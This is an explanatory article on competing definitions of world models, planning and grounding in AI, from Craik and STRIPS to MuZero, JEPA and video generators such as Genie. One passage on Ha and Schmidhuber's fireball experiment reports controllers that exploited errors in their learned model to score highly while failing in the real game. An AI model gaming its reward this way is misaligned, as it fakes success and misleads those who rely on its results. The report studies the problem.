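# World models, planning and grounding in AI: competing definitions and what they do to assessment

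## The three terms and where they came from

AI researchers use three everyday ideas to describe what goes on inside a system. A world model is, loosely, something in the system that represents the part of the world the system deals with. Planning means working out a course of action before taking it. Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. People ask about all three in robots, game-playing programs and large language models (the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), partly because the answers bear on how a system will cope with untested situations.

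There is no agreement on what the terms mean. The word "model" was troublesome long before AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* describes it as highly ambiguous, with no uniform terminology among scientists or philosophers. In AI, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what the participants were arguing about.

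### A town with six junctions

Suppose a town has six junctions in two rows. A, B and C run from west to east in the northern row, and D, E and F lie directly south of them. Streets connect neighbours within each row and also connect A to D and C to F, but not B to E. A program gives driving directions in this town. The user types a start and a destination, and the program prints a list of moves such as "east, east, south".

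The *state* is the set of facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. Here, those facts are the junction where the car is and, if the council sometimes closes streets, which streets are open. An *action* is one thing the driver can do, in this case move in one of the four compass directions. The definitions of state and action affect each other. If the program printed "left" and "right" instead, the state would also have to include the direction the car is facing.

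The *transition function* is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. In symbols, T(A, east) = B. With every street open, the whole function fits in a small table:

| Car at | north | east | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | B | D | – |
| B | – | C | – | A |
| C | – | – | F | B |
| D | A | E | – | – |
| E | – | F | – | D |
| F | C | – | – | E |

Following a route means applying the function once for each move: T(T(T(A, east), east), south) = F. If chance affects the result, for example because drivers sometimes miss a turning, the function gives a probability for each possible next state, P(next state | state, action).

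A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed and what its user wants. A policy can use the table above, but it doesn't have to. The town allows 30 trips (six starts, five destinations each), and a programmer could store the right first move for each one. For trips to F, the stored move would be east from A, east from B and south from C. The list gives correct directions for every trip without recording where any move leads.

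An even shorter policy does nearly as well, getting 28 of the 30 trips right. If the destination is in the other row and a street crosses to that row from where the car is, the car takes it; otherwise it drives towards the destination's column. This is a *heuristic*, a rule that gives the right answer in many cases without tracking the full state. It fails from B to E and from E to B because the car is already in the right column but no street there crosses to the other row.

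Much of the current argument is about programs that nobody wrote as a table, a list or a rule. A *sequence model* is a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word, turn or move. Engineers could train one on thousands of written trip records, each a line like "A to F: east east south", adjusting the network until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next. They never show it the table. If the network then prints good directions, it is hard to tell from the outside whether what it learned resembles the transition table, the stored list, the heuristic or some mix of them.

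Researchers therefore examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a *probe*, a simple and usually linear function, to predict one chosen fact from those numbers. For the driving program, they would record the activations after each move on many trips, note which junction the car would be at, and fit a function that predicts the junction from the activations. If the probe also works on trips they didn't use to fit it, the activations contain the car's position in a form that a simple function can read.

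The network might still not use that information. Li and colleagues explain that this is why probing studies often add an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. For example, when the car is at C on a trip to F, the correct next move is south. A researcher alters the activations until the probe reads E, then lets the network continue. The correct move from E is east, so a switch from "south" to "east" is evidence that the network was using the stored position. If it still prints "south", the probe has probably found a fact that plays no part in the directions, or has found it in a form the network does not use.

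### World models, from Craik to machine learning

Accounts of world models usually start with *The Nature of Explanation*, a short book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). Craik proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and so can try out alternatives before committing to one. His example was an engineer who judges whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges and driving trains over them. He divided the process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into events, by building the bridge or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

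Craik defined a model broadly. It had to share the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time, but it did not have to look like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it traces the height of the tide by adding together oscillations of different frequencies. Craik also accepted that every model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object. The overview *What are mental models?* credits an earlier version of the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it in the mind.

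Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, successfully answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, and how difficult it then was to extend hand-made models to more complex settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

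The alternative to building a model by hand was to have a network learn one. *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber's (2020) retrospective on his group's work in Munich, describes a 1990 design with two recurrent networks (networks with feedback connections, which can process sequences). One, the controller, chooses actions. The other, which he called the world model, learns to predict their results, and the controller uses its predictions to look several steps ahead and select the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward. This is Schmidhuber's own account of his priority, and others also used the phrase that year. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) trained a world model through interaction with an unknown environment, then used a chain of copies of it to improve a proposed plan. They tested the method on a robotics task and on balancing a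 pole. The term reached a wider public in 2018 with *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber presented an agent that could train entirely inside an environment generated by its own model.

### Planning as a search for actions

Planning entered AI through logic. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), written for a conference in December 1958, proposed a program that would deduce conclusions from the sentences in its memory and act whenever a conclusion was a command. McCarthy's example, one of the first in planning, was a trip to the airport. In a later version, *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), the traveller is at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. Also in December 1958, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described a program that gave later planners the basic tactic of comparing the present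 situation with the goal, then looking for an action that reduces the difference.

STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute designed for a mobile robot, set the pattern. It describes a situation as a list of logical sentences, and each action by what must be true before it, what it makes false and what it makes true. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door joins the two rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. Pushing the box through the door would achieve the goal, but the robot must be in room 2 to do it, and going through the door would put it there. The plan therefore has two actions, going through the door and pushing the box back. STRIPS searches only among descriptions, so nothing has moved when the plan is finished. A separate program, PLANEX,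 then supervises the robot as it carries out the plan and checks whether each part has had the expected results.

In the driving example, the search runs over junctions. The textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* pictures each state as a point and each transition as a link between points, so that a plan is a path, and for the town the path is a route on a street map. (Later work defines a planning task more formally.)

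"World model" had another meaning in the older literature. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) wrote of searching a space of world models, each of which described a single state, such as "the robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2". They predicted the results of actions using action descriptions, which they called operators. Twenty years later, Schmidhuber and Thrun were using "world model" for the part that predicts the results of actions.

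### Grounding

A STRIPS sentence such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1) means something to the person who typed it, but the program only combines it with other strings of characters according to rules. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in such a system could have meanings of their own that are not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might, with great effort, decipher the entries, but someone with no first language would only be led from one meaningless string to another.

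Harnad raised the grounding problem for systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. He thought networks might be part of the solution, because they could learn to pick out the features by which we recognise something like a horse, and so connect its name to sensory input. Researchers have since raised the same problem for networks that learn from text alone, and whether it applies to them is much debated.

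### How the three depend on one another

A planner needs to predict what actions do. To find the route from A to F before driving it, a program has to predict that going east from A leads to B, which is an entry in the transition function. If the council closes the street between C and F, a program that searches the table needs two corrections, one for each direction of travel, and then finds the other route, through D and E. A program that reads from the stored list of 30 first moves has nothing to search, so it still directs the car to C and then south into the barrier. This program does not plan, though the programmer may well have planned when filling in the list.

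A world model, however, does not depend on planning. Kelvin's machine predicts tides but does not select actions, and a network could track a car's position without being able to compare routes.

Models depend on grounding in a less obvious way. Every entry in the table of junctions is still true of the town if A names the south-east corner instead of the north-west, the other junctions are swapped in the same way (B with E, C with D), and each compass direction is read as its opposite. If the street on the east side, between the north-east and south-east corners, is then closed, the entry that leads south from C to F becomes false on the ordinary reading but remains true on the reversed one, where it describes the open street on the west side. Whether the model is right therefore depends on which junctions its letters stand for. Something outside the table has to settle that, perhaps the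 user who reads "A" as the corner by the station, a camera on the car, or the drivers whose trips went into the records. Craik's third step, translating symbols back into events, assumes a link of this kind.

### One program, several verdicts

A real language model comes close to the driving program. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Harvard and MIT found that it could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed.

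In a similar result for the six junctions, the network would get all 30 trips right and a probe would read the car's position from its activations, but after the closure the network would still send cars to the barrier. Researchers could accept these findings and still disagree about whether the network has a map. One might say that the readable position is enough, or at least a good part of what "map" means. Another might reply that a map would have let the network find the way round.

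They could also disagree about planning. When giving the route from A to F, the network prints "east" first. It may have chosen the later turns before printing that word, or it may have produced each word from the ones before it without working out any later turns. The printed line would be the same in either case. Harnad drew a related distinction with a thermostat, which behaves in accordance with a rule about temperature although nobody can find that rule written inside it.

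People can also disagree about whether the program knows what a street is. Its training records contain the word "south" thousands of times, but it has never had a camera or a steering wheel. If words inherit their connection to the world from the people who use them, the drivers who made the recorded trips connect the program's words to real streets. Someone who thinks the connection has to run through the system's own senses and actions would say that only the user connects those words to streets.

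## A world model as a predictor of what actions will do

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and reward, the transition table for the six junctions counts as most of a world model. A program with such a *predictive model* can try actions internally and compare the results before acting. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's narrow definition as a learned transition function plus a predictor of reward.

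The usual alternative is imitation, in which a program learns from recorded trips which turn drivers took at each junction. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that nothing in this method lets the program improve on the drivers it copies, and that its small errors lead it into situations the records don't cover. A predictive model lets a program evaluate turns that no driver took. It also keeps facts about the town apart from the purpose of a trip, so the table that serves trips to F serves trips to C as well. And a mistake inside the model costs nothing, which matters a good deal to the owner of a robot arm. (Some theorists go further and offer a proof that any broadly capable agent must contain a predictor of this kind.)

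### The three parts

The full version of the definition has three parts. The transition model, p(next state | state, action), is the table of junctions.

The observation model, p(observation | state), describes what the agent perceives in each state. Suppose the car has a camera that shows only which streets leave the junction. At A it shows exits to the east and south, which no other junction has. B and E both have exits to the east and west only, so they look the same on camera. A program with a record of having driven east from A can work out that it is at B. This is why Zhu has the agent choose its actions based on the whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest observation.

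The reward model, r(state, action), scores each step by how good it is for the task. For trips to F, the score could be 1 for the move that arrives at F and 0 for every other move.

A world model in this sense must take the action as an input. If 70% of the recorded drivers at A went east to B and 30% went south to D, a model trained only on this traffic will predict B with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.3. These probabilities are correct for drivers, but a program can't use them to predict what will happen if it turns south.

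### An agent trained inside its own predictions

In the best-known demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three networks and first tested it on a car-racing game seen from above.

One network compresses each video frame into 32 numbers, and a decoder redraws the frame from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and redrawn frames. The next network, which is recurrent, takes the compressed frame z, the action a and its own memory h of what came before, and predicts a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t). Both networks learned from 10,000 games in which the car acted at random, and neither received any information about the score.

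The last network, the controller, computes steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of the numbers in z and h. It has 867 adjustable parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the compressor and 420,000 in the predictor. Because it has so few, Ha and Schmidhuber could train it with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly tries many settings, keeps those that score best and varies them.

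The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 trials. The agent averaged 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. When the controller received only z, without h, the average dropped to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. The predictor's memory therefore helped a great deal, but the agent never used the predictor to try out actions while driving. As Ha and Schmidhuber themselves note, it reacted at once, using h as a summary of what was likely to come next.

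Their second experiment replaced the game with the predictor during training. In the game, the player dodges fireballs in a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and 750 counts as a solution. The predictor now also estimated whether the player would die in the next step. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely on the predictor's output, feeding each predicted frame back in as the next input. They then moved the controller to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

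Some controllers had learned to cheat. They moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, or that made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which works in the real game. The predictor was only approximately right, and selecting for high scores favoured controllers that exploited its errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predictions more random, by raising a setting called temperature:

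| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player acting at random survives for about 210 steps, so the controller that scored nearly perfectly inside the model did worse than random outside it. Any system that optimises against a learned model runs this risk, and a high score inside the model is no evidence that the model is right.

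### How much of the world to represent

The predicted frames in the fireball game showed the wrong number of monsters, but the controller still passed the test. A predictive model can evidently leave some things out, though researchers who share this definition disagree about which ones.

Suppose a street lamp at B is sometimes on and does not affect driving. The town now has 12 states instead of six, because the lamp can be on or off when the car is at any junction.

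A model that predicts the whole camera image has to predict details that may not matter to the task, such as a lamp. The advantage is that nobody needs to decide beforehand what will matter, and the model has far more to learn from. As Zhu notes, an image may contain millions of pixel values, whereas a robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers. The drawback is that the network uses capacity and time on irrelevant details. Video generators take this approach furthest, and whether they have world models at all is a separate dispute.

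#### Dropping what cannot be predicted

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, favours a more abstract state. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has an encoder that turns each observation into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor that works out the next representation from the current one and the action. Training compares the predicted representation with the encoder's representation of what came next. Because the system never redraws the image, training does not penalise it for details the encoder leaves out. In principle, a lamp that flickers at random should disappear from the representation, because keeping it would only add errors, but training gives no reason to drop a lamp that follows a predictable timetable.

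The method can fail if the encoder gives the same numbers for every image, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Engineers prevent this by training the encoder first and then freezing it, or by forcing the representations to spread out. Zhu warns that the encoder may also keep what is easy to predict and lose what the agent needs, which is harder to rule out. Low prediction error does not show that a representation is what he calls "control sufficient", meaning that an agent using it can do as well as one with the full history.

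Meta's researchers applied the idea to robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They froze an encoder trained on video, then trained a predictor of the effects of actions on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, with no information about tasks or success. To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal, samples hundreds of possible actions, and predicts the representation each would lead to. It keeps the actions whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's and samples again around them. After ten rounds, the arm makes one move and the process starts over.

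In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, although it managed a simple grasp of the box in only 25%. These figures are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The same team planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to take actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each move and never completed a pick-and-place task. The JEPA system took 16 seconds per move, while evaluating ten times as many candidates. This result favours abstract prediction for planning, but the comparison was limited to one graphics card and a generator that nobody had used for robot control before.

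For pick-and-place, the researchers had supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. In *RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues supplied only a picture of the final state. Their largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of activity by 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, it succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts.

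Zholus and colleagues also found that prediction error falls smoothly as training computation grows. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In their simulated kitchens, the first ability to appear was moving the arm to a position, followed by moving it while holding an object, getting round an obstacle, and finally pushing an object towards a target, which took roughly 100 times as much computation as the first. Getting round the obstacle improved reliably with scale only after they trained on ten-step chains of the models' own predictions instead of two-step chains. Errors accumulate when each prediction becomes the input to the next, and this remains the main limit on predicting far ahead.

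Other work trains the encoder together with the part that chooses actions. *LeWAM* (2026) presents one model that can either act directly or evaluate sampled actions with its learned dynamics. According to *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), its representation omits visual features that do not affect the task, though planning with it is slow and still needs a stated goal.

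#### Keeping only what bears on reward

DeepMind's MuZero, a program for board games and Atari video games, keeps even less. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third estimates from each hidden state how promising each next move is and how much reward to expect from there on (the value). MuZero uses these functions to search through possible continuations, running 800 simulations per move in board games.

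Training compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened in play and with what the search recommended. It never compares the hidden state with the board. MuZero never received the rules for use in its search, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had them, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games.

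Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea behind such systems into a definition. Programs of this kind estimate the value of a state by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here v is the current estimate of the value of each state, A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. The number γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every pairing of policy and function, even if they predict different next states.

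For trips to F, suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 for every other move, and γ = 0.9. If the car always takes a shortest route, the value is 1 at C and E, 0.9 at B and D, and 0.81 at A. These values don't depend on the lamp. "At B with the lamp lit" and "at B with the lamp dark" are different states, but every move from B earns the same reward and leads to the same junction in both. The model can therefore merge the two, and do the same at the other five junctions, which reduces the 12 states to six. The merger is harmless for every destination unless a reward depends on the lamp, for example because a passenger pays extra to pass it when it is lit.

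Value equivalence permits much larger errors. Driving east from A leads to B, which is worth 0.9, so the update for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that wrongly has the move leading to D gives the same update, because D is also worth 0.9, so for this function v the false model is equivalent to the true one. The value function for trips to C is 1 at B and 0.81 at D. If that function is added, the true model gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the false one gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so they are no longer equivalent.

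Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the number of policies and functions grows, until only the true model is left. With six states, four possible moves and known rewards, reaching that point takes four policies (always north, always east and so on) and six functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

The quality of a value-equivalent model therefore depends on the purposes its designers had in mind. If the council closes the street between C and F, D is still two moves from F, but B is now four moves away. Even after someone corrects it for the closure, the model in which east from A leads to D gives east the same value as south, so it may send the car the wrong way.

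MuZero has this weakness to some degree. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model cannot in general evaluate policies that differ much from those that produced its training data, which prevents MuZero from planning well from scratch. In Go, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that searches of ten seconds, about 100 times longer than those used in training, worked as well with the learned model as with a perfect one. The two findings are compatible because MuZero's search concentrates on moves that its policy already rates highly, so it seldom reaches positions very different from those it trained on.

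### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun believes that language models lack a predictive model of the physical world and that making them larger will not give them one. He left Meta over this in November 2025, after 12 years. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that his new company, AMI Labs, is building world models instead of bigger chatbots. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

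According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. He argued that they do well at coding and mathematics because these consist of predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours.

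Another argument compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: Training AI on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence"), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the arithmetic. Nearly all public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or word-like units, of about three bytes each, which is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has received about 115 terabytes.

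The quantity argument is the weaker of the two. It counts raw bytes, but LeCun's own architecture is based on the claim that much of what a camera records is not worth keeping. The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and many current systems learn from images too. Zhu describes robot controllers that start from models trained on pictures and text, then learn from demonstrations of actions.

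Zhu also has a good reply to the argument about prediction. An agent's history can be written as a sequence of task, observation, action, observation, action and so on. A sequence model trained on it must predict the observation that follows each action. This is p(next observation | history, action), which LeCun says is missing, and ordinary next-word training produces it wherever the data contain such records, such as logs of typed commands and the computer's responses. Some developers of web agents have gone further and trained language models as simulators, which predict how a web page will respond to an action before the agent takes it.

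By 2026 language models were working as agents on long programming jobs, editing files, running programs and responding to the results. It is hard to argue that they have no grasp of what their actions do in that setting, and LeCun more or less concedes this in his remark about coding. But their success is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because a programming agent can usually run a command, read the error message and undo the damage, so mediocre predictions are often enough. A robot holding a glass needs better predictions because it can't undo a drop. Zhu himself cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

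Zholus and colleagues made a rough comparison on physical tasks between their JEPA system and π0.5, a controller that takes written instructions and outputs actions without searching through predicted outcomes. On pick-and-place, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of attempts and the 8-billion-parameter JEPA system in 27%. On lifting an object, π0.5 succeeded in 0% and the JEPA system in 50%. The conditions were not equal, since π0.5 received text and the JEPA system a picture of the goal, and π0.5 had extra training on data from that type of robot. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those data, which does not affect the JEPA system because its goal is a picture.

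## Whether a system that generates video or scenes has a world model

A *scene generator* produces video or three-dimensional environments. Some respond to the user as a video game does, and others turn a written description into a finished clip. Their makers present both kinds as world models. OpenAI showed Sora, a text-to-video system, in February 2024 and titled its report on the system *Video Generation Models as World Simulators*. Google DeepMind uses "world model" for Genie, which generates places a user can move around in.

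### The argument from coherent video

The argument that a video generator has a world model is that predicting video well requires keeping track of things the current frame doesn't show. Suppose engineers train a generator on dashcam footage from the six-junction town, where junctions B and E look the same on camera. A car that continues east from B reaches C, where the other street leads south, while a car that continues east from E reaches F, where it leads north. The current frame doesn't show which junction comes next, so if the network draws the right one every time, it must be retaining something that functions as a record of the car's position. Similarly, when a van passes behind a hoarding, the network has to retain the van's colour and speed while it is hidden.

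Ordinary video contains many such cases. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) lists some of the regularities found in video: objects persist out of sight, rigid bodies behave differently from soft ones, and shadows move with the light. The team argues that the internet is the only source of physical data varied enough to train a general model, since robot recordings will not reach that scale in the foreseeable future. It adds that the hard part is extracting these regularities from the pixels, where they are hidden.

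DeepMind's evidence is that its generated scenes stay consistent over time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) shows a generated Greek temple at the start of a session and after 20 and 40 seconds. The trees beside the temple stay the same even as they go in and out of view. Nobody gave the system a three-dimensional model of the temple, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe the consistency as an emergent capability.

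Parker-Holder and Fruchter also argue that an explorable scene has a practical use as a training ground for other agents. They connected Genie 3 to SIMA, DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional virtual settings, and gave SIMA goals to reach in the generated worlds. Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goals, so it could only predict the result of each movement, which is how a predictive model is supposed to be used. The test checked compatibility, though, and they report no success rates or results on transfer to real surroundings. Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers trained on the least random predictions did very well in the generated fireball game but failed in the real one, and better-looking scenes do not remove that risk.

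### How the next frame comes about

Genie 3 starts from a written description and generates one frame at a time, 24 times a second. Each new frame depends on the description, the frames so far and what the user has done:

P(frame_{t+1} | description, frames up to t, user inputs up to t)

If the user turns left, the next frame shows the view a little further to the left. If the user returns to a place after a minute, the system has to refer back to what it generated a minute earlier, fast enough to keep up with the controls. The system has no reward model and, apart from its size and generality, is close to Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor, which also took an action and a memory of earlier frames as input.

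A text-to-video system estimates something different:

P(frame_1, frame_2, …, frame_T | description)

A system that generates a video clip as a whole gives the user no way to act halfway through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that generating frame by frame is harder, because small errors feed into later frames and accumulate.

Genie 3's memory reaches back about a minute. A drive around the edge of the six-junction town could start at the station at A and return there through B, C, F, E and D. If the drive takes 40 seconds, the system can still refer to its first view of the station, but if it takes 90 seconds, the system may well draw a different building.

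A system with explicit geometry avoids this by storing the place itself. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, a company founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, describes one such system. Atlas ties each input photograph to a camera position, then generates new views along with depth maps, which record how far away each visible point is. From these it can build a point cloud or a set of "Gaussian splats", small blurred blobs of colour fixed in space that together look like a solid scene. Once the station is stored, it is there whenever the camera returns. The company's earlier product, Marble, also outputs collision meshes, surfaces that a physics engine uses to work out where objects touch. But stored geometry doesn't move by itself, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider worlds generated frame by frame far more dynamic.

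Genie 4, which Google showed in October 2026, makes it harder to tell which part of a system keeps its scenes coherent. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind's explanation that Gemini, Google's language model, monitors and steers the scene between the user's inputs. A story may therefore stay on course partly because of Gemini, which makes its consistency weaker evidence about what the frame generator tracks. The scenes also still drift. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that they stay consistent for at most two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) ("Google launches the world model Genie 4"), the positions and appearance of objects can change after long exploration or complicated edits, and users currently get about one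 minute of continuous control.

### Physical laws or similar cases

A generator could produce a convincing falling ball without having learned anything general about falling, by reproducing the most similar of thousands of examples in its training data. Testing it on cases outside that data can help distinguish general learning from copying, but such tests are difficult with a commercial system because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on.

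In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained their own generators on simulated videos of simple shapes. Each video followed a known law, such as motion at constant speed or an elastic collision. The researchers gave the generators the opening frames of a video and measured the speeds of the shapes in the continuation. The predictions were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the training range. Outside that range the errors were about ten times larger, and neither more data nor larger networks closed the gap.

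In one of their experiments, a generator trained on fast balls moving left and right, but no slow ones, sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball moving right. No law of motion permits that, but it makes sense if the network was matching the ball to a similar training example that moved left. In another experiment, a network trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Colour mattered most in determining which cases counted as similar, followed by size, speed and shape.

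The same study also has a result that favours the optimists. Increasing the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically abnormal videos from 67% to 10% when the test scenes combined familiar kinds of object in new ways. Internet video contains far more combinations, so fewer situations will be new to a generator trained on it. Such a generator may be right in nearly every case a user tries without having learned a physical law. Whether it has learned one hardly matters to a film-maker, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to test a machine in conditions that nobody has filmed.

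Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025) to test finished commercial systems against real footage. They filmed each of 66 events twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. The events involve solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. A system receives the first three seconds, or a single frame if that is all it accepts, and generates the remaining five. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. Two recordings of the same event never match exactly, so a score of 100% means that the generated video is as similar to the real footage as the two real takes are to each other.

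The best system scored below 30%. Sora scored about 10%, although its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones, so a realistic look evidently didn't guarantee correct motion. However, Sora was at a disadvantage because it worked from a single frame, which doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. MAGI-1, a model Sand AI released in April 2025, later scored 56% when given the opening seconds and 30% when given one image. A low score can thus reflect missing information as well as poor physics. A system also loses points for an outcome that was possible but didn't happen.

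Video and scene generators have gone through several generations since these tests, so the old scores are weak evidence of how well current ones perform. The gap between realistic appearance and accurate physics has persisted, however. Tian, Hou and colleagues write in *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) that recent benchmarks repeatedly expose a gap between visual plausibility and a persistent underlying state. According to Mynavi News, Google still lists complex physical interactions and long-term consistency among Genie 4's unsolved problems.

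The newest evidence on geometry is more favourable. World Labs gave Atlas sets of photographs with their camera positions and had it predict the 3D position of the point shown at each pixel. Its average relative error across seven benchmarks was about 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best specialised open-source model, and it had the lowest error on six of the seven. Its error was under 1% on three benchmarks and 6% on the hardest. Atlas has learned a lot about how scenes are laid out in space. The test involves no forces or collisions, so it doesn't show whether Atlas can predict what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table.

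### Five attempts at a common definition

Researchers could agree on all these results and still disagree about what counts as a world model. In 2026, several groups tried to define the term. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its abilities to perceive, interact and remember. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets out three ascending levels. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li and her company, World Labs, sort systems by what they output. The Shanghai team's definition concerns what a system has compressed, and Tian and colleagues' definition concerns whether its internal state persists and changes as events unfold.

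The last column of the table applies each proposal to an ordinary text-to-video model, which takes a sentence and returns a clip. Zeng and colleagues and World Labs state their own verdicts. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Proposal | Requires | Excludes | Text-to-video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, April | Internal representations built from perception, simulation that responds to actions, long-term memory | Text-to-video, code generation, web search, video avatars | No |
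| Chu and colleagues, April | Level 1: prediction one step ahead. Level 2: long simulations that respond to changes and obey the laws of their domain. Level 3: revision of the model when evidence contradicts it | The policy that chooses actions, which is a separate component | Level 1 at least in part; level 2 only if it passes tests |
| World Labs, June | One of three outputs: images (renderer), the state of a world (simulator) or actions (planner) | No type of generator | Yes, as a renderer |
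| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, July | A compressed model of how physical states change, able to handle all kinds of sensory data arriving at different rates from a limited viewpoint | Systems that merely predict pixels, words or trajectories | Incomplete at best; depends on what it has learned internally |
| Tian and colleagues, November | A persistent state that changes in response to interventions and is corrected by new observations | Generators that lack any of these, however realistic | No |

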